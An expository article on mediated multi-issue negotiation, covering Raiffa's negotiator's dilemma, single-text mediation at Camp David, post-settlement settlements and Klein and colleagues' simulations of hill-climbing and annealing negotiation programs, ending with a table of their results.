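# Mediated multi-issue negotiation: whether an independent mediator is needed to find jointly profitable deals

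## Packages of issues, efficient deals and the two ways of bargaining

In multi-issue negotiation, the parties bargain over several items at once, such as price, delivery date and warranty length. They seldom give these items the same relative importance, so each can give way on something that matters little to it in return for something that matters more. In mediated negotiation, an independent person or computer program looks for such exchanges by questioning both sides and proposing complete deals to them.

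Howard Raiffa, a mathematician and decision analyst at Harvard, set out much of the theory in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982). Computer scientists have since built on it in automated negotiation, the design of programs that bargain for people or firms. Both he and they study how negotiators agree to one deal when all of them would have preferred another available deal. In *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* (2003), Raiffa describes classroom exercises in which students bargained for principals who had given them scores for the possible outcomes and a minimum acceptable score. He was surprised by how widely the signed contracts varied, and the students missed gains available to both sides.

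### One order, three issues, eight packages

Suppose a buyer and a supplier are negotiating an order. They have three *issues* to settle, and each has two possible settlements: the price can be low or high, delivery fast or slow, the warranty long or short. A *package* is a proposal that settles every issue, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 packages. Raiffa advises negotiators to work together to list the issues and possible settlements before they make any offers, and then to evaluate the list separately and in confidence.

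Each party does so here by spreading 100 points over the outcomes it wants. The buyer gives 20 points to a low price, 50 to fast delivery and 30 to a long warranty. The supplier gives 60 to a high price, 15 to slow delivery and 25 to a short warranty. A party's *score* for a package (economists say "utility") is the sum of the points it collects. If *p*, *d* and *w* stand for price, delivery and warranty, and each equals 1 when the buyer gets its way on that issue and 0 when the supplier does, then

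buyer's score = 20*p* + 50*d* + 30*w*

supplier's score = 60(1 − *p*) + 15(1 − *d*) + 25(1 − *w*).

Each party also has a *reservation value*, the lowest score it will accept, which depends on what it could do without this deal. If the buyer rates another firm's standing offer at 40 points, the buyer should not accept a deal worth 30 here. In this example, both parties have a reservation value of 40.

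| Price | Delivery | Warranty | Buyer | Supplier | On the efficient frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | slow | short | 0 | 100 | yes |
| low | slow | short | 20 | 40 | no |
| high | fast | short | 50 | 85 | yes |
| high | slow | long | 30 | 75 | no |
| low | fast | short | 70 | 25 | no |
| low | slow | long | 50 | 15 | no |
| high | fast | long | 80 | 60 | yes |
| low | fast | long | 100 | 0 | yes |

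A package is *Pareto-efficient* when no other package is better for one party without being worse for another. The package with a low price, slow delivery and a short warranty, written (20, 40) with the buyer's score first, is far from efficient, because (50, 85) is much better for both parties. The four efficient packages, (0, 100), (50, 85), (80, 60) and (100, 0), form the *efficient frontier*. Under (0, 100) or (100, 0), one party would get nothing and walk away. That leaves (50, 85) and (80, 60), which differ only in which party gets the warranty it prefers.

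Suppose the two sides try to be fair by splitting every issue down the middle, including price, delivery date and warranty. If a halfway settlement is worth half the points, each side scores 50. The deal clears both reservation values, so they may well sign it. But both would prefer (80, 60), which gives the buyer 30 more points and the supplier 10 more. Improvements that leave every party at least as well off and at least one better off are called *joint gains*. Moving from (50, 50) to (50, 85) is also a joint gain, although only the supplier benefits.

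The parties want opposite things on each of the three issues, so changing any single entry in a row of the table helps one side and hurts the other. Both can gain only if two or more issues change together. Starting from (20, 40), suppose the buyer concedes the price and the supplier concedes delivery. The buyer gives up 20 points and receives 50, while the supplier gives up 15 and receives 60.

The ratio of the buyer's points to the supplier's determines which issues should go to whom. It is 50 to 15 for delivery, 30 to 25 for the warranty and 20 to 60 for the price. If the supplier starts with everything and the issues go to the buyer in that order, the scores run from (0, 100) to (50, 85), then (80, 60), then (100, 0). These four points are the whole frontier when each issue must go entirely to one party. If the parties may also settle an issue partway, the frontier includes the straight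 lines between those points, and (50, 50) lies well inside it.

Efficiency alone does not determine which point on the frontier the parties should choose. Many technical papers look for the highest *total score*, the sum of the parties' scores, which they call "social welfare". Here the highest total is 140 points, at (80, 60), compared with 135 at (50, 85). The package with the highest total is always efficient, since any joint gain would raise the total further, but packages with lower totals can be efficient too. Adding the scores also treats a buyer's point and a supplier's point as equal, which the scoring does not guarantee. Whether (80, 60) is fairer than (50, 85) is a separate question.

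### Direct bargaining

The usual way to reach a deal is *direct bargaining*, in which the two sides exchange offers and counteroffers without a third party. In the version that game theorists study most, one side proposes a package, and the other can accept it, propose a different one or quit. After a counteroffer, the first side has the same three choices. This continues until one side accepts or quits, or a deadline passes.

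How the parties group the issues can determine whether they reach an efficient deal. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2011), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, compared three procedures for two self-interested programs: bargaining over the whole package, over all the issues at the same time but separately, or over one issue after another. When the programs settle each issue separately, neither can concede on price in exchange for better delivery terms, so the trade that produced the joint gains above is impossible. In this model, only bargaining over whole packages leads to efficient deals. A buyer and supplier who work down a list and meet halfway on each item will arrive at (50, 50), even if neither is stubborn or careless.

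If they negotiate over whole packages, the buyer and supplier could do well without a mediator. Each opens with its ideal, (100, 0) for the buyer and (0, 100) for the supplier, and then concedes as little as it can. The buyer loses least by conceding on price, which takes 20 points from its score, so its next offer is (80, 60). The supplier loses least by conceding on delivery, which takes 15 points from its score, so it offers (50, 85). After one concession each, they have found the only two packages that are both efficient and acceptable, and they still have to agree on the warranty.

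That result depends on two conditions. Each side has to concede first what it really values least, but a supplier who notices that the buyer badly wants fast delivery has good reason to pretend that speed is expensive and demand something in return. Each side also has to know which concession matters least to it, which is easy with three issues but can be very hard with a hundred.

### Mediators, facilitators and arbitrators

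UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, defines mediation in its model provisions for investment disputes as an attempt to reach an amicable settlement with the help of a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution upon the parties". That limit separates a *mediator* from an *arbitrator*, who hears both sides and decides. An arbitrator could order a high price, fast delivery and a long warranty, and under binding arbitration the buyer and supplier would have to accept it. In a variant called final-offer arbitration, each side submits a sealed offer and the arbitrator must pick one of the two without changing it.

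A *facilitator* has a weaker role than a mediator and only runs the talks. A facilitator may persuade the buyer and supplier to discuss delivery before price, or to keep talking when tempers rise, but only the parties propose packages. A mediator, in the sense used here, may propose (80, 60), which either party may refuse. Usage outside the technical literature is looser. UNCITRAL's notes on mediation describe the mediator's task as helping the parties communicate so that they can find a solution, which a facilitator might also do. Raiffa treats the roles as a range from weak facilitation to strong mediation and arbitration, and one person can move along it. If both parties promise in advance to accept whatever the mediator proposes, the mediator is in effect an arbitrator.

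Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, describe how a mediator program works. It puts a *query* to each party about a package, uses the replies to narrow its search, and repeats this with other packages until it has a deal to recommend. In a value query, the mediator asks what a package is worth to the party. For a high price, fast delivery and a short warranty, the buyer would reply "50". In a comparison query, the mediator asks only which of two packages the party prefers. The buyer would choose the package above over one with a low price, slow delivery and a short warranty, without having to reveal that it is worth 30 points more. Comparison queries reveal less, but the mediator needs more of them.

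Mediation differs from auctions for bundles of goods in that the mediator asks about preferences gradually, as it needs to know them. In these auctions, Robu and Klein explain, the organiser collects every bidder's complete preferences at the start and computes the best allocation in one step. A mediator may find a good deal without learning large parts of each side's preferences.

Another form of mediation uses a *single negotiating text*. The mediator writes a draft, the parties criticise it, and the mediator revises it in response. Neither side has to make an offer or defend a draft of its own. Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, credit the technique to Raiffa's 1982 book and call it a standard approach to complex negotiations between people.

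### Independent and linked issues

The buyer in the example values fast delivery at 50 points regardless of the price and the warranty. Its issues are *independent*, so three numbers are enough to calculate its score for all eight packages, and its ideal deal combines the best outcome on each issue taken alone. Most automated negotiation programs have assumed preferences of this kind.

Real preferences often lack this convenience. Klein and colleagues give the example of someone buying a couch, whose value to the buyer depends on whether it matches the chair that will stand beside it. Suppose that the couch alone is worth 30 points, the chair alone 20, and the matching pair 75. The extra 25 points belong to neither piece of furniture. If *c* is 1 when the couch is in the deal and *h* is 1 when the chair is, the score becomes

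score = 30*c* + 20*h* + 25*ch*.

The last term counts only when both are present. The couch and the chair are *linked issues* because the value of one depends on how the other is settled. Links can also lower a score. In one of Robu and Klein's illustrations, a buyer values one item at 7 and another at 5 but the two together at only 7, which could happen if either would do the same job. Supply contracts contain many links because a manufacturer needs certain combinations of materials at certain times and has little use for half of a combination.

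Linked issues make concessions harder to value. A party that gives up the chair loses 45 points if the couch stays in the deal and 20 if the couch has already gone, so the chair has no single value. Links also greatly increase what a mediator might have to learn. A party with 50 independent yes-or-no issues can describe its preferences with 50 numbers. If any two of those issues may be linked, it may need up to 1,225 more, one for each pair, and links among three or more issues add others. Klein and colleagues point out that a party then has difficulty finding even its own ideal package. Two parties who each start from their ideal and concede slowly towards the other may miss deals that both would have preferred.

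### Do the parties need a mediator?

The buyer and supplier can see the joint gains in their order because the table shows both columns. In a real negotiation, each sees only its own column. The question is whether they can find the better packages by themselves or need an independent mediator.

Raiffa would bring in a mediator because the parties cannot safely reveal their preferences to each other. If the buyer admits that it will take any deal worth at least 40 points, the supplier can refuse (80, 60) and hold out for (50, 85), confident that the buyer will sign. A mediator who keeps confidences can hear the truth from both and look for a package that neither could have identified alone.

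Computer scientists put more weight on the size of the search. Fifty issues with two possible settlements each give about 10^15 packages, too many to examine one by one, and links between the issues rule out shortcuts. Robu and Klein hold that for such complex deals a mediator is "almost always needed to find jointly profitable outcomes".

Economists give a third reason for a mediator, which would apply even to a deal with few packages. What a party learns during the talks changes what it will accept. For example, a supplier who discovers that the buyer has no other supplier will no longer settle for 60 points. Someone therefore has to control what each side learns, and a mediator who hears both sides and passes on only part of what they say may secure agreements that open conversation would prevent.

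The opposing view is that the parties can manage without a mediator. In the model that Fatima and colleagues analyse, programs that know little about each other's preferences still reach efficient deals by exchanging offers of whole packages. *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (2016) extends direct bargaining to linked issues, on the grounds that mediated methods depend on a mediator that both sides trust, which some settings may not have.

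## Raiffa's case: the parties cannot safely tell each other what they want

Raiffa came to mediation from mathematics. In his doctoral work at the University of Michigan in the early 1950s, he studied arbitration schemes, which are rules for choosing an outcome based on how each of two parties scores every possible outcome. An arbitrator needs those scores before applying such a rule, and much of Raiffa's later writing is about how to get them from people who have good reason to keep them private.

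### What openness costs

If the buyer truthfully tells the supplier that fast delivery matters more to it than the price or the warranty, the supplier can exaggerate the cost of fast delivery and agree to it only in return for a high price and a short warranty. The buyer then signs at (50, 85), which still beats its other offer. If it had let the supplier believe it cared most about price, it could have given up the low price in exchange for fast delivery and a long warranty, and scored 80.

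A buyer that discloses its reservation value as well can lose even more. The supplier can insist on the high price and the short warranty and bring delivery only four-fifths of the way to the speed the buyer wants, which leaves the buyer with 40 points and the supplier with 88. A guarded buyer can do the same to an open supplier by taking fast delivery, a long warranty and a third of the possible price cut, which gives the buyer about 87 points and the supplier 40. If both disclose everything, they can agree on a deal on the frontier that splits the warranty, the one issue that still divides them, and gives the buyer 65 points and the supplier 72.5. If neither discloses anything, suppose they split every issue and get 50 points each.

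| Scores (buyer, supplier) | Supplier open | Supplier guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer open | 65, 72.5 | 40, 88 |
| Buyer guarded | 87, 40 | 50, 50 |

Each party gets more by staying guarded, whatever the other does, but when both stay guarded, each gets less than if both had been open. David Lax and James Sebenius, in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), named this the negotiator's dilemma. Openness helps *create* value by showing where the joint gains lie, but it exposes the open party when the two sides *claim* their shares. Raiffa likewise warns, in *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation*, that a negotiator who shares information too freely in the search for joint gains may weaken their own side's claims.

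Raiffa distinguishes full, open, truthful exchange, in which the parties tell each other the whole truth, from partial exchange, in which they tell the truth but keep their reservation values hidden. Partial exchange would be enough to find the good packages in the example, because the frontier depends only on how each side weighs the issues. But going first is risky, because a buyer that reveals its points to a supplier that reveals nothing may still end up with 50 points.

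The table also describes a single deal between parties who do not expect to meet again. Raiffa advises anyone facing an aggressive opponent to emphasise future dealings, because a supplier that wants the next order has less to gain from taking advantage of the buyer on this one.

### What the students missed

Raiffa held both sides' score sheets in his classes, so he could see when a pair had missed a deal that would have been better for both. He described one such exercise in a talk at a State Department conference in June 1983, published in *International Negotiation* (Bendahmane and McDonald, 1984). Students played a city and its police union, bargaining over starting and top salaries, holidays, two-officer patrol cars, the fate of 14 suspended officers and several other issues. Some were reasonably pleased because they had beaten the minimum in their instructions. Then the pairs compared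 results and found that both the city and the union in one pair had done better than their counterparts in another. The students first thought there must be a mistake.

At the same conference he described a simpler exercise over a single price. The owner of a halfway house should accept no less than $300,000 for it, and a developer should pay no more than $550,000. Pairs with identical instructions settled at prices as far apart as $325,000 and $500,000. But any price between the two limits divides the same $250,000, so a pair that agreed on one missed no joint gain. Pairs could lose value only by failing to agree on a sale. Raiffa's argument about hidden trades therefore applies only to negotiations over several issues, such as the police contract.

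The police exercise is weaker evidence for the dilemma than it first appears. The students were surprised because they had assumed that one side's gain must be the other's loss, which Raiffa elsewhere lists as a common error among negotiators. People who believe this will not look for trades, even if they could safely tell each other what they want. Better training might correct the assumption without a mediator. The dilemma explains missed joint gains only when negotiators know that such gains exist and still withhold the information needed to find them.

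### A draft that neither side has to defend

One of Raiffa's remedies is the single negotiating text, in which the parties criticise a mediator's draft instead of making offers. Roger Fisher, the Harvard law professor who founded the university's Program on Negotiation with Raiffa, taught it as the "one-text procedure", and he and William Ury popularised it in *Getting to Yes* (1981). In their version, the mediator does not ask for concessions while the text is being revised. When further changes no longer help, the mediator asks the parties to accept or reject it.

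In the buyer's order, the mediator might open with the even split, worth 50 points to each side, and privately ask each what is wrong with it. The buyer complains most about delivery, and the supplier about the price. The mediator's next draft sets fast delivery and a high price, and leaves the warranty halfway. It is worth 65 to the buyer and 72.5 to the supplier, so both prefer it, and the buyer never had to offer to pay more. Both sides still have complaints, but any further change would hurt at least one of them. After a few failed attempts to improve the draft, the mediator stops and asks for a decision.

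Neither party stated a number, but their complaints revealed their priorities, so it matters that the mediator heard them separately. If the buyer had complained about delivery in front of the supplier, the supplier could have charged more for faster delivery. Parties can also exaggerate their complaints in private, and the choice of first draft may favour one side, which raises the question of whether mediators are fair.

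Raiffa took part in such a negotiation himself. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, twelve countries from both sides of the Cold War worked out a charter for a joint research institute. The talks had become confusing, with several rough proposals in circulation, so the delegates asked the British scientist Solly Zuckerman to merge the proposals. Raiffa recalls that the merged text at first contained a lot of standard wording and left many points open. The delegates then adjusted it towards their own preferences until all of them could accept it, on the understanding that no point was final until they had agreed on the whole text. Only the institute's location went to a vote. Zuckerman had no power over any of the governments, so this is fairly good evidence that a neutral draft can help by itself.

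#### Camp David, 1978

The most famous single text had a far more powerful author, President Jimmy Carter. In September 1978 he brought President Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Menachem Begin of Israel to Camp David for thirteen days. In *Camp David Negotiations*, Eilts, Lewis and colleagues (1994) look back on the summit as former American officials, most of whom were there. Carter had expected the two leaders to clear up their misunderstandings face to face and agree on broad principles within two or three days. Their first meetings went so badly that he kept them apart for the rest of the negotiations.

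The Americans took over the drafting. According to Samuel Lewis, then ambassador to Israel, they wrote a paper, collected comments separately from the Egyptians and the Israelis, revised it and repeated the process, always keeping control of the text. Harold Saunders, the assistant secretary of state for the region, prepared an early version on September 9, according to the State Department's *Constructing Frameworks for Peace*. In *Draft Text Prepared by the Assistant Secretary of State*, he wrote as though Sadat and Begin had already agreed, and left a blank for the summit's end date. Carter wrote the first draft of the Egyptian–Israeli agreement by hand. William Quandt, who was on the White House staff, recalled that agreement came "some twenty versions later". The Cairo Review's *Witnesses of Peace*, which draws on his memories, gives the number as twenty-three.

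The method worked better on some issues than on others. Begin refused to have one document covering both Egypt's Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967, and the Palestinian territories, so the single text became two. The talks on Sinai went fairly well. In a remark that Bendahmane and McDonald print, Ury explains that Egypt cared most about sovereignty and Israel about security, so each could have what it wanted most. No such trade was available on the West Bank and Gaza, because Begin was convinced that Israel should never leave and Sadat needed at least a commitment in principle that it would.

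Early in the second week, with the Palestinian text stalled, Carter formed a small drafting group with his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, the Israeli attorney general, Aharon Barak, and the Egyptian official Osama el-Baz, and worked with them for many hours. Barak then had to persuade Begin, and el-Baz had to persuade Sadat. Barak's success with Begin rescued the text. Lewis believes that Begin accepted wording from Barak, a member of his own delegation, that he would never have taken directly from Carter or Sadat.

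Camp David is strong evidence that a go-between can be indispensable when two leaders cannot sit in the same room. It is weaker evidence for Raiffa's argument about secret preferences, because the priorities that made the Sinai deal possible were hardly secret. Carter also had power, unlike the mediator in the theory. Raiffa describes him as a mediator "with clout", and Quandt remembers him making some strong threats. Carter could change the consequences of a refusal, which exchanging drafts could not do.

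An agreement reached through a go-between can also fail over points that its text does not settle. Carter believed that Begin had promised to freeze new settlements throughout the later talks on Palestinian autonomy, but Begin never accepted that he had. According to Eilts and colleagues, the quarrel badly damaged relations between the two men and was one of the main reasons the autonomy talks failed.

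Drafting failed in one of Raiffa's cases, a European Union negotiation over natural gas with nine issues. He judged that the text with which the Dutch presidency started in the first half of 1997 was unacceptable and could not be amended. The Luxembourg presidency that followed used a list of the issues and possible settlements for each to help governments share information about their interests, and found a deal that all could accept.

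### Improving a deal after signing it

Raiffa's short article *Post-settlement settlements* (1985) describes a remedy that begins only after the bargaining is over. The parties reach whatever deal they can by themselves and sign it. They then invite an analyst to look for a better one, which either party can veto. If either does, the signed deal stands.

Suppose the buyer and supplier sign the even split at (50, 50). The analyst then interviews each in confidence about how it weighs the three issues, and learns that the buyer would gladly pay the high price for speed and a long warranty. The analyst proposes a new contract at (80, 60), and if both parties are sensible, they replace the old one with it.

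Being frank is much less dangerous after the parties have signed a deal. Before signing, a party that reveals how little it would accept may be pushed down to that level. After signing, it has a contract worth 50 and can't lose any of that value without its consent. Raiffa adds that the parties need not disclose their reservation values even to the analyst, because the signed deal replaces both values. The analyst only needs to know which trade-offs each side would accept.

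Some of the old conflict remains. The supplier may resent an improvement that gives the buyer three times the supplier's gain. It may also overstate the cost of a long warranty in the hope of a proposal closer to (65, 72.5), where it would gain 22.5 points instead of 10. If both sides know from the start that an analyst will later propose improvements, each has a reason to fight harder over the first contract, since every later proposal must improve on it. That could cause more early deadlocks, which no later stage can fix.

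Vetoing a proposal also does not undo what it has revealed. When the supplier reads the analyst's package, it can infer that the buyer will pay a high price for fast delivery. If the buyer then rejects the package, it has disclosed this without getting a deal, and the supplier will still know it when they negotiate the next order.

### The neutral joint analyst

Raiffa calls someone who does this work from the beginning a *neutral joint analyst*, part mediator and part decision analyst. He introduces the role through a letter in which a fictional analyst, Norman J. Altman, offers his services to two parties about to negotiate. Raiffa admits that he identifies with the character.

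Altman first meets the parties together and separately to list the issues and possible settlements. He then asks each side in private how much of one thing it would need to justify giving up some of another, and what it would do if the talks failed. He expects them to tell him the truth, though not necessarily all of it, and each party decides what he may pass on. Finally, he looks for a package that is efficient and fair. The parties can commit in advance to accepting it, or they can reach their own deal first and have him try to improve it. He suggests they try him out on an easy problem that matters little to either.

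Anyone who has both score sheets can calculate which packages are efficient. Choosing among them requires a rule, and Raiffa considers several. One, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the package with the highest product of the two parties' gains over their reservation values. Another expresses each party's gain as a share of the largest gain it could get, and picks the package whose smaller share is largest. The results below assume that both reservation values are 40 and that each issue goes wholly to one side.

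| Package | Buyer's gain | Supplier's gain | Product | Buyer's share of its best gain | Supplier's share of its best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 85) | 10 | 45 | 450 | 25% | 100% |
| (80, 60) | 40 | 20 | 800 | 100% | 44% |

Both rules select (80, 60). But suppose the supplier tells Altman that it cannot accept less than 55. Its apparent gain at (80, 60) drops to 5, and the products become 300 for (50, 85) and 200 for (80, 60), so both rules now select (50, 85). By overstating its reservation value by 15 points, the supplier has raised its true score from 60 to 85, even though Altman has kept every confidence and computed everything correctly.

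Raiffa expected parties to be reluctant to reveal their reservation values even to a neutral analyst, so he proposed a double auction, in which both sides submit sealed figures at the same time and a deal follows only if the figures are compatible. The risk is that the parties miss a deal that would suit both. In the sale of the halfway house, an owner who asks for $450,000 and a developer who offers $400,000 will fail to make a deal, although any price between $300,000 and $550,000 would suit both. Raiffa concluded that old-fashioned haggling might work better for sales where the only issue is price. The post-settlement procedure handles the problem more neatly, because the analyst can read the contract the supplier has just signed, so the supplier cannot exaggerate its value as easily.

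### Which parts need a third person?

Altman tells his clients that his advantage comes less from being clever than from being "privy to information that each of you lack". If so, much of his job doesn't require a person. For an order with three known issues, a sealed computer program would be enough. It could hold both score sheets, list the efficient packages, apply a rule chosen beforehand and show the parties only the result. Raiffa did calculations of this kind with a spreadsheet. The parties would have to trust that nobody could read what they had entered, and they would be as tempted to enter false figures as they are with a mediator.

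It would not work for a party that cannot fill in the score sheet. In *The Art and Science of Negotiation*, Raiffa describes a company vice-president who is unsure of his options and has trouble sorting out his own trade-offs. Governments have this trouble on a larger scale. Raiffa guessed that Ellsworth Bunker, the American negotiator of the Panama Canal treaties, spent perhaps 95 per cent of his effort on disagreements within the United States government. A skilled questioner can help such a party work out what it wants, but that questioner need not be neutral. A party might speak more freely to its own adviser than to someone who is also advising the other side.

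Many negotiations also lack a fixed list of possible settlements. After the war of 1973, Israeli forces surrounded an Egyptian army, and both countries wanted control of the road that carried its food and medicine. According to one participant in the conference that Bendahmane and McDonald recorded, Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, split control of the road into two issues. Israel wanted to be sure that no weapons went down the road, and Egypt wanted to avoid the appearance of Israeli control. The eventual arrangement put United Nations checkpoints on the road. The two sides were opposed on the original issue but could trade across the two new ones, which no program could have found from their scores for "control of the road".

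Kissinger was an outsider, but insiders can be inventive too. The Cold War research institute went without an agreed name for about a year, until Raiffa, an adviser to the American side, suggested "applied systems analysis". The delegates liked it because none of them had a fixed idea of what it meant. Fisher told the 1983 conference that mediators and negotiators both get power from finding a solution that fits both sides' interests together.

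A third person is hardest to replace where the parties distrust or dislike each other. Negotiators tend to think less of a proposal because the other side made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. A proposal from a neutral person avoids this. Raiffa once helped two brothers divide an art collection after they asked for help because they knew that doing it alone would endanger their relationship. That reason would hold even if each brother knew the other's scores. Sadat and Begin also needed someone to carry drafts between them.

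Negotiators can also make open conversation safer without hiding anything. Fisher recommends separating inventing options from deciding whether to accept them, and he tried this with unofficial stand-ins in the border conflict between Peru and Ecuador. He brought eleven influential people from the two countries, such as former ministers and retired military chiefs, to Cambridge, Massachusetts, for a week of joint brainstorming, with Raiffa among his helpers. The participants could not commit their governments, and the rules barred any attempt to claim a share. The week still required a facilitator, but he did not have to keep anyone's secrets. Both governments later praised Fisher's contribution, and interviews with the participants suggested that they had gone home and argued for peace.

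### How often do deals fall short?

Raiffa's claim is more modest than the one Robu and Klein make for complex deals. Discussing how two parties can share financial risks, he writes that they could struggle through by themselves, but that a neutral joint analyst would make the job much more efficient. He thinks negotiators use such help too seldom.

Raiffa is less careful about how much value real negotiators waste. In 1983 he told the diplomats that both sides miss joint gains "very often", though his chapter on international negotiation says only "often". He also told them that the harder and vaguer the problem, the less efficient the outcome. He could prove that his students missed joint gains because he had written the score sheets for their exercises. Real negotiations have no such score sheets, so his claim about them is a conjecture based on his students and his long experience with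 negotiations. Experiments have since tested his claim about the classroom more rigorously.

Raiffa himself weakened this case in his last major book on the subject, *Negotiation Analysis* (2002). He had introduced full, open, truthful exchange as an ideal against which to measure ordinary bargaining, but was surprised to find that when people set out to make a deal in the real world, "this ideal is often the reality". He contrasts such deals with disputes, where the parties are settling an old grievance and collaborate less. By that account, a buyer and a supplier who hope to trade for years might show each other their score sheets, whereas business partners who have fallen out would be wise to show theirs to a third party instead.

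## The search case: one draft, many linked issues and a mediator that proposes changes

A buyer and a supplier who show each other their score sheets can still miss the best package if their deal covers many linked issues. *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) bases its case for a mediator on this difficulty.

Klein and colleagues tested their argument on computer programs that bargained with each other. As Raiffa did with his students, they had both sides' score sheets, so they could estimate the efficient frontier and measure how far each deal fell short of it.

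### Why small concessions go wrong

In one test, two programs bargained directly over 40 yes-or-no issues. Each opened with the best package it could find for itself. With each later offer, it had to reduce the number of issues on which the two offers differed, while trying to give up as little of its own score as possible. When the issues were independent, the offers moved along the frontier from both ends and met at an efficient package.

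Slow concession works here because a program can easily find its smallest concession. It compares the 40 issues, and the package it ranks just below its current offer differs on only one of them. Each side can also infer preferences this simple from the other's offers and work out which concessions the other would value.

When issues are linked, a package worth slightly less to a party than its current offer may differ from that offer on every issue. Suppose a manufacturer is ordering a motor, a battery and a charger, each of which comes in a 12-volt and a 24-volt version. A full 24-volt set is worth 100 points to the manufacturer and a full 12-volt set 95, but any mixed set is worth 40 at most because the parts do not work together. If the manufacturer starts by asking for 24 volts, its smallest concession is to switch all three parts to 12 volts, which gives up only 5 points. If it considers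 changing only one part at a time, every concession seems to lose at least 60 points, so it refuses to concede, even if the supplier has a warehouse full of 12-volt parts.

The manufacturer could find the small concession by listing all eight packages. Klein and colleagues argue that when issues are linked, the only way in general to find the smallest concession is to list every package, and large deals have far too many to list.

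When they repeated the test with linked issues, the offers drifted further from the frontier as the two sides converged. The final deals averaged 94% of the best total score. The researchers found this striking because each program's preferences were fairly easy to search on their own. A simple method that always took the steepest available improvement brought a single program to about 97% of its best score. Some of the shortfall may come from the test's rule that each offer had to be closer to the other side's, which prevented a program from proposing a more distant package even if both sides would have preferred it.

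### One draft with a hundred clauses

Klein and colleagues then used Raiffa's single negotiating text in a simulation. Their contract has 100 possible clauses, each either in the draft or out of it, which makes 2^100 possible packages, or about 10^30. Checking them all at a billion a second would take about 30 trillion years.

Each of the two programs has its own *influence matrix*, a table of 100 rows and 100 columns filled with random numbers between −1 and +1. If *S*ᵢ is 1 when clause *i* is in the draft and 0 when it is out, and *H*ᵢⱼ is the number in row *i* and column *j*, then

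score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *H*ᵢⱼ*S*ᵢ*S*ⱼ.

A number counts only if the clause for its row and the clause for its column are both in the draft. The numbers on the diagonal, where the row and the column belong to the same clause, give the value of each clause by itself. A draft with only clauses 3 and 7 would score *H*₃,₃ + *H*₇,₇ + *H*₃,₇ + *H*₇,₃. The researchers drew new matrices for every run so that the results did not depend on one particular pattern of links.

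Links between clauses affect the score far more in this set-up than the clauses themselves. Adding a clause to a draft that already has 50 brings 101 new numbers into the score, one for the clause and 100 for its links. Whether a clause raises or lowers a program's score therefore depends almost entirely on what else is in the draft, and the effect can reverse several times as the draft changes.

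The mediator does not see either matrix. It starts with a random draft, changes one randomly chosen clause, and asks both programs to accept or reject the result. If both accept, the new draft replaces the old one. Otherwise, the mediator keeps the old draft. It then tries another random change, and continues for a fixed number of proposals. The same procedure would work with more than two parties, since any number can vote.

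The simplest voter is a *hill-climber*, which accepts a draft only if it scores higher than the last one both sides accepted. In a companion paper, Klein and colleagues report that two hill-climbers averaged 98% of the best total score when the issues were independent and 87% when they were linked.

The 98% figure cannot hold for independent issues in general. The issues in the buyer's order were also independent, but every change to a single issue hurt one of the parties, so two hill-climbers would veto every proposal and be left with the mediator's starting draft. The method needs many clauses that both sides like or both dislike.

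The 87% is also lower than the 94% that programs reached by exchanging offers, so a mediator that only circulates drafts and collects vetoes may do worse than no mediator. The two figures are not strictly comparable, though, because one test had 100 issues and the other seems to have had 40.

### Accepting a worse draft for a while

Hill-climbers can get stuck even when a contract has only two linked clauses. Suppose clause A commits two firms to a common standard for spare parts, and clause B commits them to pool their stocks. Either step alone costs both firms money, but together they save more than they cost.

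| Clauses in the draft | First firm's score | Second firm's score |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 10 | 10 |
| A only | 7 | 8 |
| B only | 8 | 6 |
| A and B | 15 | 14 |

Both firms would prefer a draft with both clauses, worth (15, 14), to the current draft, worth (10, 10). But the mediator changes one clause at a time, and both firms like a draft with only one of the clauses less than the current one. Hill-climbers therefore reject either clause on its own and stay at (10, 10).

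Klein and colleagues therefore tried a second kind of voter, the *annealer*, which sometimes accepts a draft that lowers its score. It does so with probability

P(accept) = min(1, e^(−loss/*T*)),

where the loss is the number of points by which the new draft falls short of the last accepted one, and *T* is a number called the temperature. If the new draft is better, the loss is negative, the exponential is greater than 1, and the annealer accepts for certain. At a high temperature an annealer accepts almost anything. The temperature falls during the negotiation, so by the end the annealer votes like a hill-climber.

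The technique comes from optimisation. Lang and Fink (2014), in *Learning from the Metaheuristics*, trace it to a method for simulating how heated materials cool. They note that it is certain to find the best solution only as the number of steps grows without limit, so in practice it usually finds a good solution but cannot guarantee the best one.

Suppose both firms anneal at a temperature of 3 and the mediator proposes clause A. The first firm would lose 3 points and accepts with probability e^(−1), or about 0.37. The second would lose 2 points and accepts with probability e^(−2/3), or about 0.51. Both accept with probability 0.37 × 0.51, or about 0.19. For clause B, where the losses are 2 and 4, the probability that both accept is about 0.14.

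Once one clause is in the draft, the mediator is equally likely to propose adding the other or removing the first, and both firms accept either change because it raises their scores. The draft would take about 14 proposals on average to reach (15, 14) if the temperature stayed at 3, and more than 400 if it stayed at 1. An annealer therefore starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually, so that the firms are unlikely to undo the finished contract. At a temperature of 3, they would accept the removal of a clause from it a little less than 1% of the time, and at 1, less than once in a million proposals.

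### Each party does better by refusing

Klein and colleagues ran the 100-clause simulation with every pairing of the two kinds of voter. The table below gives the total score as a percentage of the best possible total, and each party's score as a percentage of what it would get from the package that suits it best. The first party's score is listed first.

| | Second party hill-climbs | Second party anneals |
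|---|---|---|
| First party hill-climbs | total 86%; own scores 73% and 74% | total 86%; own scores 99% and 51% |
| First party anneals | total 86%; own scores 51% and 99% | total 98%; own scores 84% and 84% |

Two annealers do better than two hill-climbers, both in total and individually. But a party that anneals against a hill-climber ends up with only 51%. While its temperature is high, it accepts many changes that help the hill-climber but leave it worse off, and the hill-climber never accepts a loss in return. Klein and colleagues call such a party a "chronic conceder".

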